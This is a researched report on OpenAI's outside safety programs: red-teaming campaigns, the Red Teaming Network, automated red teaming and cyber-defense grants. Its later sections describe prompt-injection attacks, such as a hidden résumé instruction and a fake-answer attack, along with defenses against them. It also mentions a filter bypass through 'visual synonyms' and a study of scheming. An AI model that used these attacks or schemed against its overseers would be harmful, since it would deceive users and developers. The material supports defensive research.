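# OpenAI's external safety funding, red-teaming network and research partnerships

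## What outside safety work is and how to judge its independence

Since 2022, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to help find and reduce the dangers of its AI models. Some test a model under contract before the company releases it. Others receive money or free use of the models for their own research. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work on its premises, with access to some internal models and records.

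Outside safety work can produce knowledge about AI safety that anyone can read, check and build on, and it can help OpenAI test its products better. A program may contribute a lot to one and little to the other, so it matters how each program works and who controls it.

### What OpenAI is

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models and sell them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. It still controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints its entire board. The Foundation then held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Transformer's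 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the October 2025 reorganization also removed the caps on investors' profits.

OpenAI (2024) reported in a May 2024 safety update that it already had more than a hundred million users. It earns money by releasing models, and a bad test result can delay a release. It also needs customers and regulators to believe that its products are safe. Outside experts help it release models and win that trust, whether or not the public learns anything from them. The Foundation also has a financial interest, because its wealth rises with the value of the company it controls. Two commitments weigh against these interests. In its 2018 principles, which Euronews (2026) compared with a newer version, OpenAI promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained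 a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganization, regards that as the most important concession the two officials won.

### Why a developer wants outsiders

OpenAI's outside safety work started with red teaming, which means structured attempts by people or software to find harmful or unintended behavior in an AI system. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the company's own reasons for hiring outsiders to do it.

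One reason to use outside testers is their specialist knowledge. Few AI researchers can judge whether a model's plan for a biology experiment would work, so OpenAI asked scientists to examine the plans that its o1 models produced. Outside testers may also find risks that the staff missed. People testing the speech feature of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 got around its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", which are requests for things that only look like the blocked content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

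The remaining reason is credibility. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organization Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making a related point about the growing value of an outside opinion.

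Of the three reasons for outside safety work, credibility depends most on independence. A virologist who spots a dangerous answer helps OpenAI even if she tells no one else, but her word reassures the public only if she was free to reach and report an unwelcome conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes in the United States and Britain also test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does choose most of the other outsiders who test them before a release. Weak outside checks can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people, and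 cites a New York City law on audits of hiring software whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

### The forms it takes

In contracted red teaming, OpenAI's staff choose the testers, write their instructions and usually prescribe a format for the findings. They also decide which version of the model the testers will see, often a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. The staff then turn the findings into tests they can rerun with little effort. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' originals, and used the enlarged set to check whether the system refused or rewrote forbidden requests. The public sees the results mainly in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. OpenAI maintains a standing pool of people for this work, called the Red Teaming Network.

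With a grant, the outsider proposes the project and OpenAI supports it with cash or API credits, which are prepaid use of its models through the programming interface. The main examples are the Cybersecurity Grant Program and the Superalignment Fast Grants, though OpenAI has also put money into safety grants that other organizations award. Researchers without a grant can sometimes get credits, or earn a bounty by reporting a flaw.

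In joint studies, people from OpenAI and an outside organization work on the same project. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists several with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In one of them, the two organizations stress-tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Los Alamos National Laboratory has worked with OpenAI on biological risk.

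Pre-release evaluation is closer to an inspection, in which an organization such as METR, or a government institute such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute, examines a model before the public can use it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside laboratories use their own methods to reach their own assessment of a particular capability. Where an experiment is too expensive for outsiders to repeat, they may review OpenAI's version instead, as they did with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained it toward dangerous abilities to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the final training process in response.

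In embedded assessment, the newest form, outside evaluators work on the developer's premises, where they can examine internal tests and records as well as the model.

### Independent, additional, or an extra pair of hands

Three terms help distinguish these arrangements. Research is independent when people outside OpenAI decide its question, method and published conclusions. Testing capacity is outside labor or expertise that OpenAI directs at its own models and release decisions. Research is additional when nobody would have done it without the support in question.

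The industry also sees outside testing as a way to add capacity. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says one use of outside assessors is to supplement a developer's expertise. It explains that assessors in this role design tests for a specialized field or provide extra staff in a busy period, and are less concerned with judging the developer's safety claims. This is a legitimate use of outsiders, since a company without enough biologists to test a model before release has good reason to hire some.

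Independent research is not additional if it would have happened without OpenAI's support. A well-funded university group might accept a grant from OpenAI for a paper it would have written anyway, in which case the money changes little. Testing capacity can be additional in a strong sense, because no outsider can examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. Additionality is much harder to establish than independence because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The best available evidence is indirect: whether the researchers had other funding, whether rejected applicants did the same work anyway, and whether the project needed something only OpenAI could supply.

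### Four questions

Independence is easier to examine, because contracts, grant calls and published reports contain evidence of it. The main questions are who chose the research question, what access the outsiders had, who paid, and who decided what they published. These overlap with the demands in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories from universities, evaluation organizations and elsewhere.

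Developers or funders and outside researchers usually share the choice of what to study. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities for red teaming, since they know the model best, and that outsiders then narrow or widen them. Some testers receive a fixed list of dangers to probe, while others get open-ended instructions. A funder or developer can also choose a field and let others choose the questions within it. In September 2026, OpenAI named four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. An assessor working in one of these areas may still ask something OpenAI would not have asked, but a danger outside all four will probably get less attention.

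An outsider's access determines what they can find out. The most basic level is the product that any customer can use. Deeper access can include unreleased checkpoints, versions without safeguards, the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer) and, at the deepest level, the company's internal records. Deeper access isn't better for every purpose. A version without safeguards shows the model's underlying abilities more clearly, but only the released product has all the protections that users will encounter, and by then it is already in use. Deeper access also tends to come with stricter secrecy, so an outsider may find a problem but not be free to describe it.

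OpenAI states that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be direct payment, credits or other help with the cost of using its models, and OpenAI says it never depends on the results. This policy rules out the crudest kind of influence, but people have other reasons to please a company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists job offers, past employment, donors with shares in AI firms and the hope of being invited back. He criticizes AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, because its employment check covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant. In one of his cases, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report that evaluated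 the company, and the report's checklist did not show the earlier job. His cases are evidence of ties and gaps in disclosure, but not that anyone softened a finding.

Control over publication usually begins with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars outsiders from revealing what they learn without permission. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester may publish for academic purposes only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and evaluation organizations have published reports on its models after such reviews. A right to approve gives a developer more control than a right to redact, which lets it remove confidential material but not block the whole report.

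Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms that the nonprofit research laboratory accepted in November 2026. Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. However, Transluce may state publicly that the restrictions affected its conclusions, which at least lets it warn readers that something is missing.

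### One biologist, two projects

Suppose OpenAI hires a virologist for three weeks to test an unreleased model. She signs an NDA and receives a checkpoint without safeguards. Her task is to judge the model's uplift for a novice trying to grow a virus, meaning how much its help improves the novice's performance. She scores the model's answers on a form, and OpenAI summarizes the exercise in two sentences of a system card.

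In autumn a researcher wins an OpenAI grant to study whether students notice the mistakes that AI models make in laboratory instructions. She runs the study on the model version now on sale and publishes the paper in a journal. The grant terms give OpenAI no say over the text.

| Question | Spring: the test | Autumn: the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the research question? | OpenAI | The biologist, within the topic of the grant call |
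| What access did she have? | An unreleased checkpoint without safeguards | The released model, through the API |
| Who paid? | OpenAI, through a fee | OpenAI, through cash and API credits |
| Who decided what was published? | OpenAI | The biologist and the journal |

The same person did testing for OpenAI and then independent research, and OpenAI paid for both, so the source of the money doesn't distinguish the two. She had deeper access as a tester but less freedom to publish. If the checkpoint she tested in spring made a mistake that bears on her autumn paper, she may be unable to mention it. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts loosens this restriction slightly by exempting noncommercial research results obtained with the generally available version of a model. Under a clause like that, she could repeat the experiment after release and publish whatever she found, but it would be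 too late to warn anyone before the release.

Whether the paper was additional is a separate matter. If her university would have paid for it, it was not.

### Why both purposes fit in one program

Real programs are seldom as clear-cut as the biologist's two contracts. An evaluation organization may design its own test, run it on an early checkpoint and publish a report, while OpenAI uses the same result to decide whether the model is ready. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to combine several functions of outside assessment. Work that OpenAI directs can also benefit the outsiders who do it, as when a paid test leads to a paper. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teamers see new models early, which may give them an unfair advantage over other researchers. Conversely, a grant recipient may build a defensive tool that OpenAI later finds useful in its own products.

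For the same reason, nobody can judge the balance between the two purposes from a headcount or a budget. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* puts the number at over 100 in its account of OpenAI's practices, with 45 languages and backgrounds in 29 countries. Those figures are good evidence of breadth, which matters for finding failures in languages that OpenAI's staff do not speak, but they don't show whether the testers chose their own questions.

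Dollar amounts are also a weak measure of outside safety work. A thousand dollars in API credits costs OpenAI only the computing the researcher uses, and is worth little to someone whose main expense is salaries. A larger sum also doesn't necessarily mean more independent work, since a large budget may pay for labor OpenAI would have had to hire anyway, and a small grant may fund the only study that contradicts the company.

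## 2022–2024: from invited testers to the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI began using outside experts to test unreleased models in 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2. Before then its own staff did most of the adversarial testing, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the risk assessments for the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex as preliminary. In February 2022 the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to a press article kept by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI followed one of their main suggestions and opened the system only to trusted users at first, starting with about 400 people. By mid-May the early users had created more than 3 million images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced better text filters and plans to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list.

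### The GPT-4 testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting outside experts the same month, about seven months before the release. More than 50 took part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company approached people who knew about fairness, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare, among other subjects. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still under development. The experts found the base model, which had only been trained to predict the next word of a text, too awkward to use well.

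Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If OpenAI paid 50 people at that rate, it spent between $50,000 and $200,000 on testers in total, a small expense for a flagship model.

The interviews also suggest that OpenAI made more progress on dangerous instructions, which a model can learn to refuse, than on bias and error, which can appear in any ordinary answer. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, found that the model could help someone design a chemical weapon, and OpenAI acted to keep such answers out of the public version. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw answers to security questions become considerably safer during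 the test period. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi and still found overt stereotypes about marginalized communities in later versions. The model also invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

Some testers doubted that a single round of testing before release was enough. Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that systems behave differently in real use, and she wanted a public ledger of incidents. Soon after the release, OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. OpenAI said it had tested them first, but Dan Hendrycks, another GPT-4 tester, called for much more robust safety evaluations before AI could act on the internet.

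OpenAI acknowledged that the group was skewed, with most testers having advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its way of finding testers probably favored the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

### The open call of September 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI announced the Red Teaming Network, whose members it could call on at any stage of a model's development, and invited applications from around the world. Until then it had selected a new group of people before each major release. OpenAI listed 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, anthropology, finance and linguistics. Applicants needed no experience with AI, but OpenAI looked for people with relevant expertise, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It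 also gave weight to geographic spread, underrepresented backgrounds and fluency in a second language.

OpenAI chose the members and decided which of them to contact for each project, so a member might never hear about a particular model. Each member agreed on a time commitment with the company, which could be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI paid for time spent on projects but not for membership. Members did project work under an NDA, and OpenAI warned that the work might stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their own research and discuss red-teaming practice with one another between projects. OpenAI presented the network as a complement to third-party audits.

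Applications closed on December 1, 2023. In a notice posted soon afterwards, OpenAI said it might open further rounds "in the near future". In November 2026, the page still showed applications as closed, and there is no public sign of a second round. It is unclear whether the network still operates under that name, since OpenAI does not appear to have published a membership list or announced that the network has ended.

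There is better evidence that the network was active in 2024. That March, Lama Ahmad, who led the company's external testing, introduced it to outside experts at an event that OpenAI advertised as *Red Teaming AI Systems*. The people who tested GPT-4o that spring reported 26 fields of expertise, and OpenAI lists these fields in the same words and order as in the call. This suggests that OpenAI recruited the testers through the network, or at least with the same form.

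The evidence for 2026 is thinner. For a prize challenge in April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" as well as places for new applicants. OpenAI evidently still keeps lists of testers it knows, and some people on this one may have come from the network. OpenAI's most prominent new arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, relies on organizations instead of individual experts, and the organizations named are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

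### How a campaign works

Ahmad and colleagues described OpenAI's red-teaming method in November 2024. They use "campaign" to mean a round of testing with a defined scope, which can be a whole model or a single problem.

Before a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI staff do threat modeling: they ask what could go wrong, who might be harmed, and who or what would cause it. They draw on early test results, problems with previous models and the uses they expect. The answers determine whom they invite. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own when testing GPT-4. It was more concerned with misleading images and biased portrayals of people when testing DALL-E 3. Where a trusted automated test already exists, staff may use it and reserve the experts for questions the test doesn't cover.

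The next choice is which version of the model to test. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to plan for any new abilities that testers find, but the checkpoint may need extra engineering work and may answer so poorly that testers underestimate the finished model. The results can also be out of date by the time training ends. With a later version, testers can check whether the model refuses the requests it should, and with a version close to release, they can check the filters around the model as well.

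Testers then need access to the model, and the type of access affects what they find. Those who can program can use the API to run many prompts automatically. The consumer app is closer to what users will experience. OpenAI has also built feedback tools that show several answers to the same prompt side by side, with fixed questions about each. An ordinary chat window encourages testers to explore, while a data-labeling tool steers them toward narrow tasks and yields more orderly data. Testers also get written instructions that describe the model and its safeguards in as much detail as OpenAI thinks appropriate, and explain which risks have priority.

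For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt and the model's answer, or a whole conversation. The tester adds a category, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for the rating.

OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model violated it. If no policy applies, they may write a new one or change the behavior they want from the model. Under this procedure, the company settles any disagreements with outside testers about what is safe or acceptable, which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge can occur.

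The last step is to turn findings into automated tests, as OpenAI did with the testers' prompts for DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, describes a refinement in which experts label a "golden set" of examples that the company can use to evaluate later models on the same issue. During the GPT-4 campaign, testers noticed that the model could encode text and decode it. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encode a passage for another to read.

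### GPT-4o: four phases and one repaired fault

GPT-4o could listen and speak, and few established tests existed for a model that did both. OpenAI converted many of its written tests into audio, but it also relied heavily on human testers. More than 100 outside testers worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What testers could do |
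|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Single exchanges in speech and text |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Longer conversations, with images as input |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Longer conversations, with images as input and output |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live voice conversations in the iPhone app, with video as input |

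The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. A small group explored the unfinished model, and most testers joined once there were safeguards to test. OpenAI released a text version in May, while people were still testing the voice. METR and Apollo Research made their own assessments after that release.

OpenAI made two changes in response to the finding that the model could unintentionally imitate users' voices. In the later stages of training, it used approved voices, created with voice actors, as examples for the model. It also built a separate program, called a classifier, that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice departs from the chosen one.

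In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 96% of its alarms in English and 95% in other languages were correct, so the safeguard sometimes ends a conversation unnecessarily. The model could still slip into the wrong voice, but the product would now end the conversation when it did. OpenAI assembled the test set itself, and the card doesn't include a way for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

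Other findings had less effect. Testers got the model to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional voice would make them more convincing. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and found the voice no more persuasive than a human speaker, but the study measured political preferences, not whether people came to believe falsehoods. Testers also heard the model speak some languages with a foreign accent. OpenAI said its remedies for both problems were new or still in development.

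### What automated attackers leave for people

OpenAI published a study of automated red teaming on the same day as its account of human red teaming. A known weakness of automated methods was that a model trained only to succeed tended to repeat one kind of attack that worked, while a model simply asked for ideas produced varied attacks that mostly failed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by splitting the task into two parts.

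First, a language model generates a long list of goals, each with a criterion for success, such as whether an answer explains how to commit a particular crime. Then the researchers train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward for each attempt to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Another model answers a yes-or-no question about each result, based on the criterion, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the score. When the goal is to obtain unsafe content, the reward for success is the average of this score and one from OpenAI's moderation classifier. The attacking model also gets a reward for differing in style and tactics from its earlier attempts. Beutel and colleagues obtained effective attacks that were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

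A system like this can take over the repetitive part of a tester's work, producing hundreds of variations on a known problem. It also spares people some exposure to disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such exposure can cause psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalized groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

People are still needed to notice new kinds of harm. A model can generate many goals, but it builds on examples that someone has supplied. In one experiment, Beutel and colleagues took their goals from a dataset of attempts by human red teamers, published by the AI company Anthropic. An automated search could miss GPT-4o's voice imitation, for example. OpenAI's automated tests scored transcripts of the model's speech, except when they were testing the sound itself, and a transcript doesn't show a change of voice.

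Expert judgment is also hard to replace. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to judge models' answers as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a campaign for the o1 models that included the natural sciences and AI research, two fields where few people know enough to do this.

### A loose term and results that are hard to compare

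Ten months before OpenAI described its method in full, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University questioned how much reassurance red-teaming exercises can give. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), they compared six exercises: the GPT-4 campaign, tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed about a hundred research papers.

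They found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. Organizers differed in whether they ran one round or several, and in whether they asked testers to look for one specific danger or anything harmful. They published examples of bad behavior in three of the six cases, including GPT-4, but released the full set of attacks in only one. None disclosed the complete cost. All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led a developer to withhold its model.

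These differences make the results hard to compare. If one group of testers reports fewer problems than another, the model it tested may be safer, or its members may have had less time, less skill or narrower instructions. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as the answer to every concern about safety "verges on security theater", but they also noted that in every case it had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

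OpenAI has conceded much of this. In a footnote to the 2023 call for the Red Teaming Network, it acknowledged that people used "red teaming" for a broad range of methods and said it was working on clearer language to avoid "false assurances". In its February 2024 submission to the standards agency, it stated that red teaming alone can't show how likely a model is to cause harm or how severe the harm would be. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is no panacea, citing Feffer's paper. They add that findings go out of date as a model changes, that the work is expensive, and that publishing a weakness can help people exploit it.

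That last point is a good reason to withhold some examples, but it doesn't explain why developers keep costs private. Feffer and colleagues consider cost figures fairly safe to release and useful to anyone planning a similar exercise. They also list questions for organizers to answer, such as which version the testers examined, what would count as success, what resources the testers had and who was responsible for fixing what they found. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o campaign, published seven months later, covers the versions, the number of testers and their range of languages and expertise. It omits the hours they worked, what they cost and how many of their findings led to a change.

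No exercise stopped a release, which could mean that developers fixed the serious problems in time or that they would have gone ahead regardless. Outsiders can't tell which without a threshold stated in advance. Feffer and colleagues point out that an external team may be more willing than employees to recommend blocking a release but usually has no power to block it. The DALL-E 2 testers influenced the terms of a release, but only because OpenAI accepted their advice. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red teaming should be combined with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it finds.

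### Who controlled the work

The campaigns for DALL-E 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mainly expanded OpenAI's testing capacity. The company selected the fields and the people and usually set the priorities. Open-ended instructions gave experts some freedom to decide what to investigate, but they always worked on OpenAI's model and followed its timetable.

Access to the models was the most valuable thing testers received. Some used GPT-4 months before any customer could, in versions with few safeguards, which allowed testing that could not otherwise have happened. But they could examine only how the models behaved. Ahmad and colleagues leave the study of a model's internal workings, which requires deeper access, to other forms of risk assessment.

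OpenAI paid testers about $100 an hour, so even a GPT-4 tester who worked 40 hours earned only around $4,000. That is unlikely to sway an established professor, though the prospect of another invitation may matter more. OpenAI asked applicants to the network to have no conflicts of interest, but OpenAI itself decided whether they had any.

OpenAI also decided which findings to publish. Despite the confidentiality rules, more than a dozen testers spoke to Murgia by name a month after GPT-4 came out, and several were critical. But their interviews covered only a small part of what the group had found. For the rest, the public depends on system cards, in which OpenAI chooses the examples and describes its own fixes.

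## 2023–2026: grants for research on cyber defense

OpenAI began its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023. Unlike red teamers, who tested models under OpenAI's direction, outside applicants proposed their own projects. OpenAI set aside $1 million for work that used AI to defend computer systems or measured how well AI could do so. It made awards in increments of $10,000, as cash, API credits or "equivalents".

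OpenAI suggested 16 ideas, including automatic repair of software flaws, decoys to trap intruders, and help for programmers moving old code to safer languages. It strongly preferred practical uses of AI and refused to fund projects that developed ways to attack systems. It expected grantees to license or distribute their results "for maximal public benefit and sharing".

### What applicants agreed to

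Anyone who submitted a proposal accepted OpenAI's terms for the program. *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) required applicants to disclose related past research and current projects, and any university program or outside funding that supported the proposal. This could help OpenAI avoid paying for work that others already supported, but OpenAI did not promise to reject such proposals or publish the disclosures.

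Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals. The terms don't cover ownership of the results, so they don't transfer it to OpenAI. They also don't let OpenAI review or block a publication, and they count as the entire agreement unless both sides sign an amendment. A grantee therefore had more freedom to publish than a red teamer whose contract required OpenAI's written approval.

Grantees could spend an award only on the approved project and could not sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash. OpenAI could end a grantee's participation if it decided the project exposed anyone to liability or harm. It could also use the grantee's name and a description of the project in its promotional materials.

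Applicants also acknowledged on a later form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, that the company might independently develop or fund an identical project. On the same form, OpenAI invited them to submit data on where current AI models fall short in security. OpenAI could therefore learn about its products' weaknesses even from proposals it rejected.

### Twenty-eight projects from a thousand applications

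OpenAI received more than 600 applications in the first year. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (June 2024) described eight of the funded projects, by five university groups, two companies and one individual. By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

By these figures, OpenAI funded less than 3% of the applications. If it spent exactly the original $1 million, the average award was about $36,000, probably less than an American university pays to support one doctoral researcher for a year.

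The actual average could be quite different, because neither update gives the total spent, the size of any award, or the split between cash and credits. OpenAI described only "a few" of its grantees, so outsiders can't check what most of the 28 projects produced.

### Berkeley's defenses against hidden instructions

The best-documented results come from David Wagner's security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text an AI model will read. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses a model to score résumés. An applicant adds a line in tiny type telling the model to give the top score, and the model may comply because it receives the company's request and the résumé as a single stream of text. Prompt injection was not among OpenAI's 16 ideas, so the laboratory apparently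 chose the topic itself.

One of its defenses, Jatmo, uses a model that was not trained to follow instructions. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, perform a single task, such as translation, on up to 400 texts. They used the results to fine-tune, or train further, a more basic OpenAI model that could only continue text. The new model learned that one task and treated a hidden command as more text to process.

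The researchers tested this on seven tasks. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost never against the Jatmo models. The quality of the Jatmo models' output was within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but every task needs its own model. The researchers also observed that AI companies, increasingly, were offering only models trained to follow instructions. They urged companies, which would include OpenAI, a funder of the research, to keep base models available for fine-tuning.

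StruQ protects a model that can do many tasks. A program in front of the model separates the developer's instruction from the outside text with markers that only this program can create, and it deletes any imitations of the markers from the outside text. The researchers train the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples whose outside text contains a planted instruction, which the correct answer ignores.

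StruQ worked well against attacks that people write by hand. In one of the strongest, the attacker adds a fake answer to the original request, so that the model takes the next instruction for a new task. This attack succeeded 96% of the time against an unprotected version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, and never against the version with StruQ. StruQ was much less effective against an automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters. It reduced that attack's success rate only from 97% to 58%, although the attack takes a lot of computation, with about 256,000 queries for each text. StruQ also doesn't suit ordinary chatbots, because users would have to mark which parts of their messages were instructions.

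### How the work reached products

In April 2024, two months after the StruQ paper, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a related defense in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in a web page or a tool's output. This improved resistance to attacks by up to 63% in their main tests. OpenAI later used the method in its commercial model GPT-4o mini.

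Chen, Piet and colleagues consider the instruction hierarchy a generalization of StruQ. Wallace's team cited StruQ and explained how their own approach differed. Their model still follows a user's instruction if it doesn't conflict with the developer's, whereas StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the outside text. The Jatmo paper thanks Wallace for helpful discussions, so the two groups were in contact. Several other researchers were also proposing to separate instructions from data, so OpenAI didn't necessarily get the idea from its grantee.

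The Berkeley researchers then improved their defense with Meta. In *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), they showed a model two answers to each attacked text and trained it to prefer the one that ignored the planted instruction. The strongest attack they tried on a version of Llama 3 succeeded only 8% of the time. The team later built a large open-source model that includes an improved version of the defense.

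The Berkeley researchers could not apply OpenAI's method to the same models for comparison because its implementation was not public. They instead tested GPT-4o mini through the API, where a simple attack succeeded 1% of the time, but they could not run attacks that require access to a model's internal calculations. Outsiders can therefore examine Berkeley's defenses more thoroughly than the one in OpenAI's product.

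SecAlign also has a drawback that the original tests mostly missed. In a later benchmark, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, SecAlign raised a large Llama model's security score from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity score from 96.5% to 71%.

### CoGuard and the other grantees

CoGuard, a Canadian startup, sells software that finds insecure settings in other companies' systems. OpenAI accepted CoGuard's project in December 2023 and paid the grant in February 2024, according to BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI’s Cybersecurity Grant Program*. CoGuard used OpenAI's API to write new rules for recognizing bad settings and maintain its existing ones.

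Albert Heinle, CoGuard's co-founder, called the project successful but declined to disclose the size of the grant. He gave BetaKit no measurements, such as how many of the generated rules were correct. CoGuard did describe the research publicly on GitHub, in keeping with the program's emphasis on openness. Heinle also said the company was already considering language models for this purpose when it saw the call, so the grant may have sped up a product improvement that CoGuard would have made anyway.

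Mithril Security developed a prototype that runs AI models inside a protected area of the hardware, with the aim of hiding customers' data even from the people who run the servers. The company published its tools and a paper on the design. Providers other than OpenAI could use the same approach.

Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the only individual among the eight, created free tools and training in language models for students, journalists and investigators, including those investigating atrocity crimes. Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth College was developing ways to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how AI could automate red teaming and take part in hacking contests. Offensive work is hard to exclude from such research because a tool that finds weaknesses for a defender can often find them for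 an attacker too.

### Independent, but perhaps not additional

The research grants supported independent work. The Berkeley researchers tested StruQ on models from Meta and the French company Mistral, published their code, and made a recommendation that OpenAI had commercial reasons to resist. OpenAI chose the general field and the grant recipients, but it does not appear to have controlled the research question or the conclusions.

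It is less clear that the Berkeley research depended on OpenAI's money. StruQ lists nine supporters, including the National Science Foundation, Google and the Department of Homeland Security. SecAlign does not list OpenAI, so Wagner's group could evidently continue without its support. The papers that do acknowledge OpenAI do not name the grant program. A small award may have paid for experiments that would otherwise have waited, but the group was in a much better position than an applicant with no other funding.

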